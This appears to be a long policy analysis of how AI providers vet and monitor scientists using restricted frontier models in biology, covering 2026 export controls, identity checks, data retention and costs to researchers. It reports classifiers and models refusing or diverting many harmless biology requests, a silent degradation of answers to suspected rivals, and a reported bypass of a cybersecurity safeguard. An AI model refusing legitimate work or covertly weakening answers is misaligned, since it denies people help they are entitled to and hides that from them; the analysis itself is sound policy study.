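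Drug companies have another reason to be wary. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* reports that Anthropic now does its own laboratory work and wants to develop treatments for rare diseases. Two people familiar with the effort said customers might worry that Anthropic would learn from their competing drug programmes, even though it keeps their data separate. The scientists whose prompts most need monitoring may therefore be especially reluctant to let Anthropic keep them.

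In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can store its activity records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive biological capabilities. When they detect a worrying pattern, they alert the customer directly, and its staff can review the alert without anyone at Anthropic reading the data.

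Customers can choose where to keep the data and whether to rely on fully automated review by Anthropic, but The Stack reports that the monitoring remains compulsory. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August. Anthropic planned to phase in its system during the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until it was ready. For those customers, this temporarily reopened the gap that the 30-day rule was meant to close.

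The new system solves the privacy problem by having the customer do more of the monitoring. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they will have to staff the alert queue. A large bank can do this, and its employees will understand the context better than a reviewer at Anthropic. A university's biosafety office might do the same if it has enough people.

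This arrangement works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. An alert about the founder of the three-month-old company would go to the founder. If a reseller platform qualified for the system, its operators would receive the warnings about their own customers. Storing each organisation's records separately may also make it harder to connect accounts across organisations, depending on how much of that data Anthropic's systems can combine. The arrangement therefore seems better suited to a bank that fears stolen passwords than to a small biology company with no independent oversight. Anthropic would need to vet organisations carefully before trusting them to review their own alerts.

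### A design history that users can't quietly change

Scientists also do parts of their work outside the provider's service. One might plan a project with a chat model, design a protein in a specialised tool and then order DNA from a company that knows nothing about the earlier steps. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, RAND, June 2026) proposes a record that would follow a biological design from one tool to the next. The proposal covers biological design tools, not general chat models.

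Each tool would add an entry about how it had produced or changed the design. The entries would form a hash chain, with each containing a short code calculated from the one before. If someone later altered an old entry, the codes would no longer match, revealing the change to anyone who checked. Keys tied to the hardware would sign the entries, and a shared log would allow additions but no deletions. A DNA company or regulator could then check where a sequence came from instead of relying on documents that the customer could have rewritten.

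This would show whether someone had changed the history, but not whether it was accurate or complete to begin with. A scientist could still give a false purpose, or do part of the work in a tool that doesn't keep such records.

Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature and expect more difficulty with the institutions around it. Nobody yet governs the shared infrastructure, and an audit requirement would burden some researchers much more than others. They recommend that policymakers settle governance before funding more technical development, and that groups of DNA companies test voluntary submission. They also warn that institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them. If misuse is as rare among DNA orders as in the invented example, most of the suspicious-looking records that reviewers have to read will belong to honest scientists.

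## What stands in providers' way?

Vetting and monitoring work only if a provider can find out who is using its models. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both off for everyone.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

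The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past one of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could do everything the report described. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Nationality should be much easier to check than a research purpose, since a passport states it, but Anthropic asks only some users for an identity document and accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the legal definition of a foreign national excludes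 lawful US residents, so even a Brazilian passport alone wouldn't have shown whether its holder could use Fable.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable, the public model, remained unavailable. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

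The more dangerous model came back first because officials could name the organisations that would use it. This favours gating over identity checks for everybody, because a provider can vet a short list far more quickly than it can sort a public user base. But two weeks is probably not a fair estimate of how long it takes to vet an unknown laboratory, since Mythos had gone to only a small number of partners that Anthropic already knew.

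It is also unclear how long a nationality check would have taken to build, because Anthropic never had to build one. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and promised to work with officials on standards for future models. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The threat of criminal penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to cut off even customers it was almost sure were allowed access, whereas a provider running its own vetting scheme could tolerate a few mistakes and keep most people connected.

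### False identities and dishonest insiders

Users approved for a trusted access programme face looser safeguards, so a false credential does more damage there than on a public account. A dishonest employee of a respectable institute can get the same access with a genuine credential.

Providers have tried several remedies, with mixed or unknown results. Anthropic requires identity documents from accounts that appear to be involved in resale, but the operator it banned in the chikungunya case was back within days. OpenAI requires its biology customers to confirm that they have controls against insider threats, but it hasn't published how many customers have reported a problem or what it found when it checked.

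Feldman and colleagues propose vouching by institutions as a remedy, and the government tried a rough version of it in the letter of 26 June. It cleared the partners' foreign employees as a group, relying on the employers to have hired carefully. This was quick and probably the only practical way to readmit large organisations within two weeks, but any dishonest employee of a listed company regained access along with everyone else.

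### Who is behind the customer?

A provider's customer is often a company whose own customers or staff type the prompts. Software firms build models into coding tools and sales platforms. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry sell access to Claude. In these cases, the provider may see an account name and the requests but not the people making them.

The June order also applied to this indirect use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models through internal tools, automated agents or other platforms. Some tools switch to the latest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable without choosing it. The provider has little chance of knowing who is using a model if the customer has to investigate to find out.

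Intermediaries weaken vetting because the provider checks the company that holds the account, not the people who use that company's product. They also weaken monitoring. Suppose a research app sends questions from 5,000 biologists through one account. The account's history will contain virology, toxicology and requests for help with grant applications, which together might look alarming even if no user is doing anything worrying. One user's worrying project would also be hard to pick out from the rest.

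The simplest remedy is to forbid intermediaries. OpenAI does this for GPT-Rosalind, whose customers may not offer the model through their own products. The rule protects the vetting, but it prevents honest companies from building tools for scientists who can't get approval themselves.

Another remedy is to make the intermediary check its users. Egan and Heim proposed this for cloud companies, which in 2023 had no duty in the United States to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. A company that sells access to a finished model could take on a similar duty by contract. It could also attach a stable code to each end user's requests, so that the provider could follow one person's activity without learning their name. This would work with an honest app developer, but a reseller that exists to get around regional restrictions would invent the codes.

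### Customers can go elsewhere

A strict provider risks losing customers to a more lenient one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports a complaint from Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening, though the article gives no figures for lost business. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it advertised fewer interventions, including roughly 60 percent fewer per session for some users working on cybersecurity.

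Perla's account is evidence about classifiers rather than vetting. His users objected to having their work interrupted, and a vetting scheme might have reduced the interruptions by letting approved users past some of the classifiers. The evidence on monitoring is more direct. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that keeping customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers", but doesn't say how large they are.

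Competition also makes bans less effective. Feldman and colleagues worry that a company will hesitate to ban a paying customer when it isn't certain of a violation and a competitor will take the business. A banned user loses little if another provider's model, or an open-weight model, can do the same work. Competition weakens gating too. If three providers restrict advanced virology and a fourth doesn't, both honest and dishonest virologists have a reason to prefer the fourth.

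Providers also have incentives to adopt safeguards. Feldman and colleagues describe safeguards as a kind of reputational insurance, because a well-publicised case of misuse could lead to regulation and make research institutions lose trust in the company. That risk probably matters more to a large company with famous customers than to a small one trying to win them. It also gives companies more reason to prevent spectacular misuse than ordinary misuse, which may never be traced to a particular model.

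A common standard would reduce the advantage of being lenient. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. In the meantime, it is drafting an industry framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a newly discovered safeguard bypass is and deciding how developers should respond. If competitors adopt the framework, they will find it harder to ignore a bypass that a stricter company would fix. But the draft concerns faults in safeguards, so it wouldn't stop a company from admitting customers whom another had turned away.

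### What may providers tell each other?

Banned users would find it harder to move to a competitor if providers shared their names. Feldman and colleagues modelled their shared exclusion list on banking. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act expressly permits US banks to share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, and protects them from liability if they follow its conditions. But AI providers don't appear to have an equivalent for suspected misuse of biology.

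Competition law is one reason they might want it. US antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors to refuse a customer as illegal boycotts. If one provider tells another why it banned an account, and the second decides independently what to do, the legal risk is probably modest. An agreement that all providers will ban any user one of them bans would be much riskier. The proposed list falls between these two cases, and it raises concern because Feldman and colleagues want an institution that loses the trust of the major platforms to lose access to nearly all such tools.

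Egan and Heim described a similar problem for cloud companies in 2023. A customer could stay below a reporting threshold by dividing work among several companies, so the companies would need to compare records to notice. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what antitrust law allowed companies to share. Such guidance would cost little and would also help AI providers, particularly if it distinguished exchanges about security from exchanges about prices and customers in general.

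Data protection law also requires companies to treat the people on the list fairly. In the EU and the UK, a company needs a lawful basis for passing on personal data, such as a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't override. People can usually ask to see what a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. The rules are stricter for data about criminal offences, and an entry that accuses someone of trying to make a weapon could come close to falling under them.

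These rules don't forbid sharing, and preventing a biological attack is about as strong an interest as a company could claim. But the rules do make a bare list of names hard to defend. A virologist could lose access to every major model because of one reviewer's mistake, without knowing which company made it. A better list would include the reason for each entry and how certain the provider was, and entries would expire after a fixed time. Providers could also share technical details of a suspicious network, such as payment patterns, and leave out its members' names where possible, though some of these details count as personal data even without names.

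Providers can also share information through the government. After the June episode, Anthropic promised to notify officials when it found significant misuse patterns and to give them its threat reports before publication. A government that received such reports from several companies could notice connections that no single company could see. But it would also hold a lot of information about what scientists ask AI models, and foreign users in particular might not want that.

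### Who judges a virologist's purpose?

Checking a passport takes minutes and little training, but deciding whether a project on how viruses enter cells needs a restricted capability requires someone who knows virology. Providers need experts like this in more than one field, and have to compete with universities and drug companies to hire them.

Providers have disclosed little about what this costs. Anthropic says that in the month before launching Fable 5 it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It later announced a team to watch for reports of bypasses around the clock. It gave no head counts, and neither measure concerns the people who read scientists' applications. Doubling a team within a month suggests that a rich company can find engineers quickly when a release depends on it, but virologists may be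 harder to find within the company.

As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20,000 scientists apply and a specialist spends two hours on each application. That is 40,000 hours, or about 22 people working for a year at 1,800 hours each. A frontier AI company could easily afford 22 salaries. The queue is a bigger problem, because if everyone applied at launch, the last applicant would wait a year. The company could hire more reviewers at the start, but it would have to find other work for them once the backlog cleared.

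If a provider vets 500 institutions and lets each choose its own users, even 20 hours per institution adds up to only 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five to six people. That may be one reason why OpenAI approves organisations and has their administrators assign access. But some of the work simply moves to the institutions, where somebody still has to judge the individual projects. Feldman and colleagues argue that institutions are better placed to do this. That is probably true of a large medical school, but at a small company the job may fall to the person who manages the software licences.

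Specialists will also disagree about which work to restrict. Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* makes this point about cybersecurity, where it is unclear how providers and regulators would separate especially risky work from routine work. It predicts that frightened officials would restrict too much, and that some innovators would leave the field to avoid the extra scrutiny. That prediction is untested, but separating the two kinds of work is difficult, and in biology too a provider would need specialists to do it as well as to read applications.

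### What does the law require?

Much of US federal policy on frontier models is voluntary. In *United States*, a survey of the rules, the lawyer Tam describes a federal approach built on industry-led safeguards, including government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the president's executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. This framework does not require providers to ask biologists the purpose of their work.

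Sanctions law comes closest to giving providers a standing duty to vet users. US companies generally may not do business with people on the Treasury's sanctions list, and the sanctions on Russia extend to certain cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review. Providers therefore have a legal reason to check users' names against the list, but that check doesn't show whether an unlisted user is a scientist.

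The export controls went much further while they lasted, and their legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Someone who prompts Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights. Commerce might argue that enough answers would let a competitor copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover the version of a program that users run, even though users can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

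The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, Wise reports in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The bill would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the Commerce Department lacked that power. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Senate's version covers only rented computing infrastructure, so it seems aimed more at people who train their own models on American chips than at people who prompt a finished one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order. If the courts accept that answering a prompt is an export, Commerce could require nationality checks for any model it chose.

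That possibility already affects the voluntary arrangements. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't cooperate. In June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, but objected that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A provider may therefore end up vetting users to satisfy officials even though no statute requires it.

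State laws mostly regulate what developers disclose. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws could make a provider keep its published promises about vetting, but they don't set out a procedure for checking users.

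Several federal proposals address identity but not research purposes. A bill before the US Senate (2026) would make chatbots verify users' ages. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes another, the FRONTIER Act, which would create a public register of large frontier developers and make them disclose who owns them. That is close to KYC for the developers themselves. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a grave, near-term risk, so an order like the one in June would need a court's approval.

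The Cato Institute opposes broad know-your-customer (KYC) duties for AI but accepts that they may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas. Trusted access programmes in biology are close to that exception. A law limited to such programmes would avoid identity checks for every user and, at least within one country, would keep lenient providers from drawing customers away from strict ones.

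The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply. The code covers chemical and biological risks, and it lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a suitable safety measure. Vetting is therefore a recognised way to meet this legal duty, but providers don't have to vet users if they reduce the risk sufficiently by other means.

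The UK has no statute on frontier models and relies largely on agreements with the companies, such as the one for the new biosecurity lab. British data protection and sanctions laws still apply to any vetting a provider chooses to do. A virologist in London has no legal right to be considered for access to GPT-Rosalind or Mythos, and could suddenly lose access because of a letter from the US government.

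## What do the restrictions cost legitimate researchers?

A virologist in London would notice at once if a letter from the US government cut off their access to a model. Most effects on researchers are smaller and harder to measure, such as a weaker answer or a few months' wait. The clearest figures are Anthropic's, on how often its classifiers interrupt people.

### Under 5 percent of sessions

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback to its weaker model, Opus 4.8. That figure covers all Fable users, including people who wanted help with a spreadsheet, so it does not show how often researchers were affected. Anthropic had set the classifiers to divert most requests about biology and chemistry.

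Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable handles 1,000 sessions and 20 of them are about biology. The classifiers trigger a fallback in 18 of those 20 and in another 20 sessions about cybersecurity. The fallback rate is 3.8 percent across all sessions but 90 percent for biology sessions.

Anthropic called this "early data" and published it on launch day, so it doesn't cover the months that followed. It also counts every diverted session the same, whether the user was asking about vitamins or was halfway through an afternoon's analysis. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests from various users set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Even after Anthropic narrowed the restrictions in August, one observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". These anecdotes show that the problem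 was real, but not how many people had it or how much it disrupted their work.

### What fell by 85 percent

Anthropic reported on 7 August that an update had cut biology fallbacks by 85 percent in its own tests. The update was also meant to give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. In September, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reported an 85 percent fall in false positives on benign medical queries. That claim is narrower, because a fallback is a false positive only if the request was harmless. Both figures use Fable 5's original safeguards as the baseline, so they probably describe the same improvement.

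The average doesn't show who benefited. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 900 from people asking about their health or homework and 100 from professional researchers. An 85 percent cut leaves 150. If 100 of those still come from researchers, everyday users' fallbacks have dropped from 900 to 50, or by 94 percent, while researchers have seen no improvement.

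That is roughly what Anthropic intended. The company wrote that, even after the update, Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". This is the best-documented burden on researchers, because the company that imposed it admits it.

The 85 percent figure also doesn't account for dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Each extra miss would improve the figure, because it would mean one fewer fallback. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate. The update clearly made life easier for patients and students, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it didn't weaken the defence.

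### How much worse is the weaker model?

Anthropic's main reply to complaints about fallbacks is that Opus is very capable, so a diverted user still gets a good answer. This is surely right for a question about blood pressure, but for research it depends on the task, and Anthropic's own results are mixed.

In blinded comparisons at the June launch, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. They also said Mythos had made parts of drug design about ten times faster for the company's protein designers. Both results come from Anthropic staff judging their own company's model, and the second doesn't compare Mythos with Opus. Still, a biologist who reads them will reasonably conclude that researchers lose something valuable under the fallback.

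The gap later narrowed on at least one task, designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a newer version of the restricted model, reports scores of 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6 percent for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 therefore beat Mythos 5.1, the model that scientists were waiting for in September, which scored 79.1 percent. But Opus 5.5 got its score with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists now loosens the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet as well as Mythos, which suggests that biologists run into restrictions on the weaker models too. Opus may be nearly as good as Mythos at designing proteins, but its safeguards may still block the design a particular scientist needs.

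The same page compares two versions of one model on a test of longer research tasks. The public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6 percent and the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point loss is tiny, but the test has the same weakness as the launch figure. It covers many sciences, and unaffected physics tasks would hide a larger loss on virology tasks.

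### Five months in the queue

On 9 June Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would be able to join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks". It announced the first participants on 27 August, eleven weeks later. By November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. A biologist without an early invitation may therefore have waited as long as five months to apply.

A five-month delay takes up about a fifth of a postdoc's two-year contract, but its effect on patients waiting for a new drug is much less clear. While Fable was still closed to professional biologists, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* conceded that speeding up many parts of drug development depends more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on better science. A five-month wait for a model therefore doesn't necessarily delay a medicine by the same amount. Anyone who claims that the restrictions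 are causing deaths is making a prediction, and would need to show that the withheld model could have sped up the slowest step.

Applicants also have to wait for a decision. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's parallel scheme for security specialists, gives some idea of how long. Anthropic aims to decide within two days on applications for basic defensive work and within two weeks for teams that test systems by attacking them, although demand was slowing decisions on the second kind. The top tier has no target because Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. The government also helped develop the biology programme, so reviews of sensitive biology projects could be slow too.

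Under the cyber scheme, an applicant who asks for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. The same rule in biology would make waiting less disruptive to research. For example, a vaccine laboratory could start with protein design while specialists considered its work on live viruses.

### Who loses most

Scientists outside the United States have fared worse than security specialists abroad. Before the export controls in June, Anthropic was extending its cyber initiative to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, but its biology programme began with American organisations. A laboratory in Brazil that studies a mosquito-borne virus has as much use for the restricted model as one in Texas. It can get help from OpenAI's worldwide biodefence programme if it qualifies. Anthropic's free and discounted seats are also open to scientists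 around the world, but they only lower the price of Opus and don't include the restricted model.

Independent scientists miss out on financial support as well as access. The subsidised seats are available only through heads of laboratories. Anthropic lets any researcher apply for its project credits, but counts affiliation with a research institution as part of an applicant's scientific merit. The retired professor from the cattle vaccine example would struggle to get either.

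The cyber programme avoids this by admitting individuals to its lowest tier, including independent researchers and people who hunt for software bugs in their spare time. Applicants show a government photo ID, describe their work, and may have to take a selfie. Biology may justify more caution, since a mistake could be worse, but a low tier for individuals would at least distinguish the harmless retired professor from a complete stranger.

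A firm of five people has to name a responsible person, control its accounts and document its security much as a firm of 5,000 does. Small companies also don't qualify for the free seats. The cyber programme has a separate route for small testing firms that lack an established accreditation, but it requires a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of work for clients. A similar age requirement in biology would make the three-month-old vaccine company wait another nine months, and its money could run out before then.

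Students have probably gained the most from the August update, because it was aimed partly at educational questions. They run into difficulty later, when a thesis moves from textbook biology into virology and they need the head of a laboratory to apply for access and add them. It seems plausible that some will pick an easier subject instead, as the Cato Institute predicts for innovators in cybersecurity, but this is a guess rather than an observed effect.

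### People who study pathogens in order to stop them

The restrictions most affect scientists whose work resembles the misuse they are meant to prevent. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A classifier that diverts all requests of this kind will divert vaccine developers on most days, though it may never divert an attacker.

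Gene therapy researchers face the same problem. In a test before the June launch, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at a step in designing the simple viruses that deliver these therapies. Anthropic cited the result both as a sign of promise for medicine and as a reason for the restriction, because the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. As models improve at this work, they become more useful to gene therapy researchers, but the case for restricting those researchers' access also gets stronger.

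Such scientists already need approval for hazardous experiments, which is partly why Feldman and colleagues expect vetting to cause little friction. But a biosafety committee approves a particular experiment with a particular organism, while a provider decides whether a scientist may get help with reading, planning and analysis across a whole subject. The committee is also part of the scientist's own institution, so the scientist can ask it in person for its reasons.

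### Unpublished ideas

To judge a project, a provider has to know what the scientists are working on. Scientists guard this information until they publish, since a competitor who learns of a promising target can publish first. Once they have access to the model, they disclose far more through their prompts, which may include failed experiments and half-written papers.

Anthropic says it logs every time an employee looks at the conversations it keeps, doesn't train new models on them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases. Eligible cyber customers who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's system for storing records with the customer is ready. Anthropic's page on the model doesn't mention a similar exception for life scientists.

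This can harm researchers even if none of their ideas leak. A cautious laboratory may go through the vetting and then use the model only for its second-best ideas, keeping its best project out of it.

### Passports and faces

Identity checks create a different privacy risk because scientists can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Anthropic asks some users for identity documents and selfies, which go to a contractor, Persona. Persona turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry and matches it with the document.

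Anthropic said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that the check gave those users a way to keep their access. For a wrongly flagged user, that is better than a ban. But the worry about the contractor has some basis. In a separate incident, about 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a system authorised for US government use, although it isn't clear how sensitive they were. The messaging company Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected to handing over their documents.

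Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* predicts that identity checks could slow the adoption of Claude. The effect may be smaller among professional scientists, since many already show documents to enter a secure building. But a database of approved biologists would be unusually attractive to thieves. It would link names and faces to people who can use the most capable models with looser safeguards, and attackers would want to take over those people's accounts. The obvious precaution is to delete the documents after the check and keep only a record that the person passed.

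### When the gatekeeper also does biology

A provider that decides which scientists can use its best model has some power over which research goes faster. That power is more troubling if the provider does similar research itself, as Anthropic does. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic has bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and plans preclinical work, the stage before trials in people. At the June launch, Anthropic said that one of its studies had produced strong candidates for drug design for nine of 14 protein targets, and that it was investigating them further.

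Anthropic's scientists therefore used Mythos for drug design during months when outside biologists couldn't. This head start is documented, and it would exist even if everyone acted in good faith, because a company has to test its model before releasing it and testing a model on biology closely resembles doing biology research. But the head start becomes more valuable the longer outsiders wait.

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs Anthropic's life-science work, replied that the company isn't competing with businesses that bring drugs to market. It has ruled out running clinical trials for now, partly because of concerns about competition, and concentrates on needs that industry would neglect. That should reassure large drug companies more than university laboratories, which also work at the preclinical stage and often on diseases that industry neglects. In July Anthropic (2026) invited researchers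 to apply for grants for rare disease research, so it now judges proposals in a field where it wants to find treatments itself.

The Korea Times article doesn't allege that Anthropic has refused a rival or used a customer's data, so favouritism is only a predicted harm. It would be hard to detect, because a provider can nearly always find a safety reason for turning down a virologist.

Anthropic has already used a hidden restriction outside biology. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes an intervention that made Fable 5 less useful, with no fallback or notice to the user, when it detected someone trying to build a rival frontier model. A biologist who knows about this may wonder whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits or a hidden restriction. Visible fallbacks are annoying, but scientists who see one at least know to look for help elsewhere.

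### Comparing the remedies

Appeals would help people whom a provider has wrongly refused or suspended. Anthropic says that a block doesn't by itself indicate that a user broke its rules, but the company may suspend users it suspects of doing so. A passport check can confirm who a scientist is, but it doesn't help if the scientist's project looks alarming. That scientist needs a review by a specialist who didn't make the first decision, a general explanation of the reason for that decision, and a deadline for the review.

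The cyber programme lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This is quick and takes little effort, but the same company decides again, and applicants who don't know what was wrong may resend the same evidence. Providers have a fair reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation would also help dishonest applicants. They could still say whether the problem was identity, affiliation or the research.

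An appeal might also have helped in the chikungunya case, where the researchers could have submitted publications and funding records. It wouldn't have restored their access from unsupported countries, but it might have cleared their names with the other companies and authorities that Anthropic had informed.

With institutional accounts, most scientists don't have to apply individually, and they can complain directly to the person who assigns access. But these accounts don't help independent researchers, and they make a junior scientist's access depend on a boss. A university could also refuse a risky but legitimate project to protect everyone else's access. Institutional accounts work best alongside a separate way for individuals to apply.

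Publishing the criteria for access is probably the easiest improvement. The cyber programme lists alternative kinds of evidence, so a small firm without a well-known accreditation can use client references or a redacted report. A biology version might accept a grant award, a committee's approval or references from verified scientists. Publishing the list would help impostors a little, but much less if the evidence is hard to fake. Anthropic asks security specialists for links to public registries and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Clear criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot, because a rejected rival could point to the criterion it met.

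None of this removes the conflict of interest, because the provider still applies the criteria, but an independent admission body could. It would review scientists' documents and project descriptions under a duty of confidentiality and tell the provider only which accounts had passed, for which subjects and until when. Scientists wouldn't have to reveal unpublished ideas to a company that might be working on the same disease, or give their passports to several providers.

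Such a body would have its own problems. Its reviewers would be biologists, some of whom would compete with the applicants, as already happens in grant review. If every provider followed its decisions, one mistake could shut a scientist out of all their models. It might also review applications more slowly than a company that wants customers. Providers would still be responsible for misuse, so they would insist on the right to suspend admitted users who later behaved suspiciously.

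A reasonable compromise would be for providers to decide routine applications under published criteria, and for the independent body to decide contested refusals and applications from possible competitors. That would keep the body's caseload small and use it where the provider's judgement is least trustworthy. It should be funded by several providers or with public money, so that no single company could threaten to close it after an unwelcome decision.

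## How much misuse would these defences prevent?

Vetting takes researchers' time, limits their access and requires them to give up some privacy, so it matters how much misuse it stops. No provider seems to have published a direct test of this. Any estimate has to start from how much models help would-be attackers and how easily attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

### Nobody has published a direct test

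A test of vetting would be fairly easy to design. A provider could hire people to apply to its trusted access programme with false credentials and count how many its reviewers admit. To test gating, it could give volunteers a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project and compare the results of those who had the full model with those of volunteers who had the fallback. Providers may have run such tests privately.

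The closest published work tests filters. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, put biology questions to several commercial models and passed the answers through extra filters that could add a warning, cut part of the answer or withhold it. With Claude Opus, the whole system intervened 55 percentage points more often on dual-use questions than on harmless questions about the same topics, but the provider's own refusals accounted for the entire difference. One added filter contributed nothing, and the other made the system slightly less selective.

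A provider could make the same mistake when it reports how many requests a new gate has blocked, because the model might have refused many of them anyway. Mahato also found that Opus 4.8 refused 33 percent of a set of legitimate biology questions before any added filter acted, while Gemini 3.5 refused none. A filter placed after the model can't undo a refusal, so to help scientists, a trusted access programme has to relax the model's own refusals as well as the software around it, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind.

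In a further test on 104 pairs of questions, the system was still stricter with the adversarial ones. However, Mahato wanted it to intervene on no more than 20 percent of harmless questions, and the true rate could have been as high as 52 percent with one filter and 41 percent with the other. Mahato doesn't claim that the system reduces biological risk, and the experiments didn't involve checking who the user was.

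The evidence on vetting itself consists only of lists of likely weaknesses. *BioTIER*, which recommends access tiers for verified scientists, mentions shared credentials, spoofing, uneven oversight by institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent. It does not estimate how often any of these would let a dishonest person through.

### How much do models help novices?

Even perfect vetting and access restrictions could remove only the help that a model gives to people who would misuse it. Studies that measure this help, known as uplift, therefore give an upper limit on what these defences could achieve.

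*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome.

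This result is weak evidence that models don't help, because hardly anyone in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

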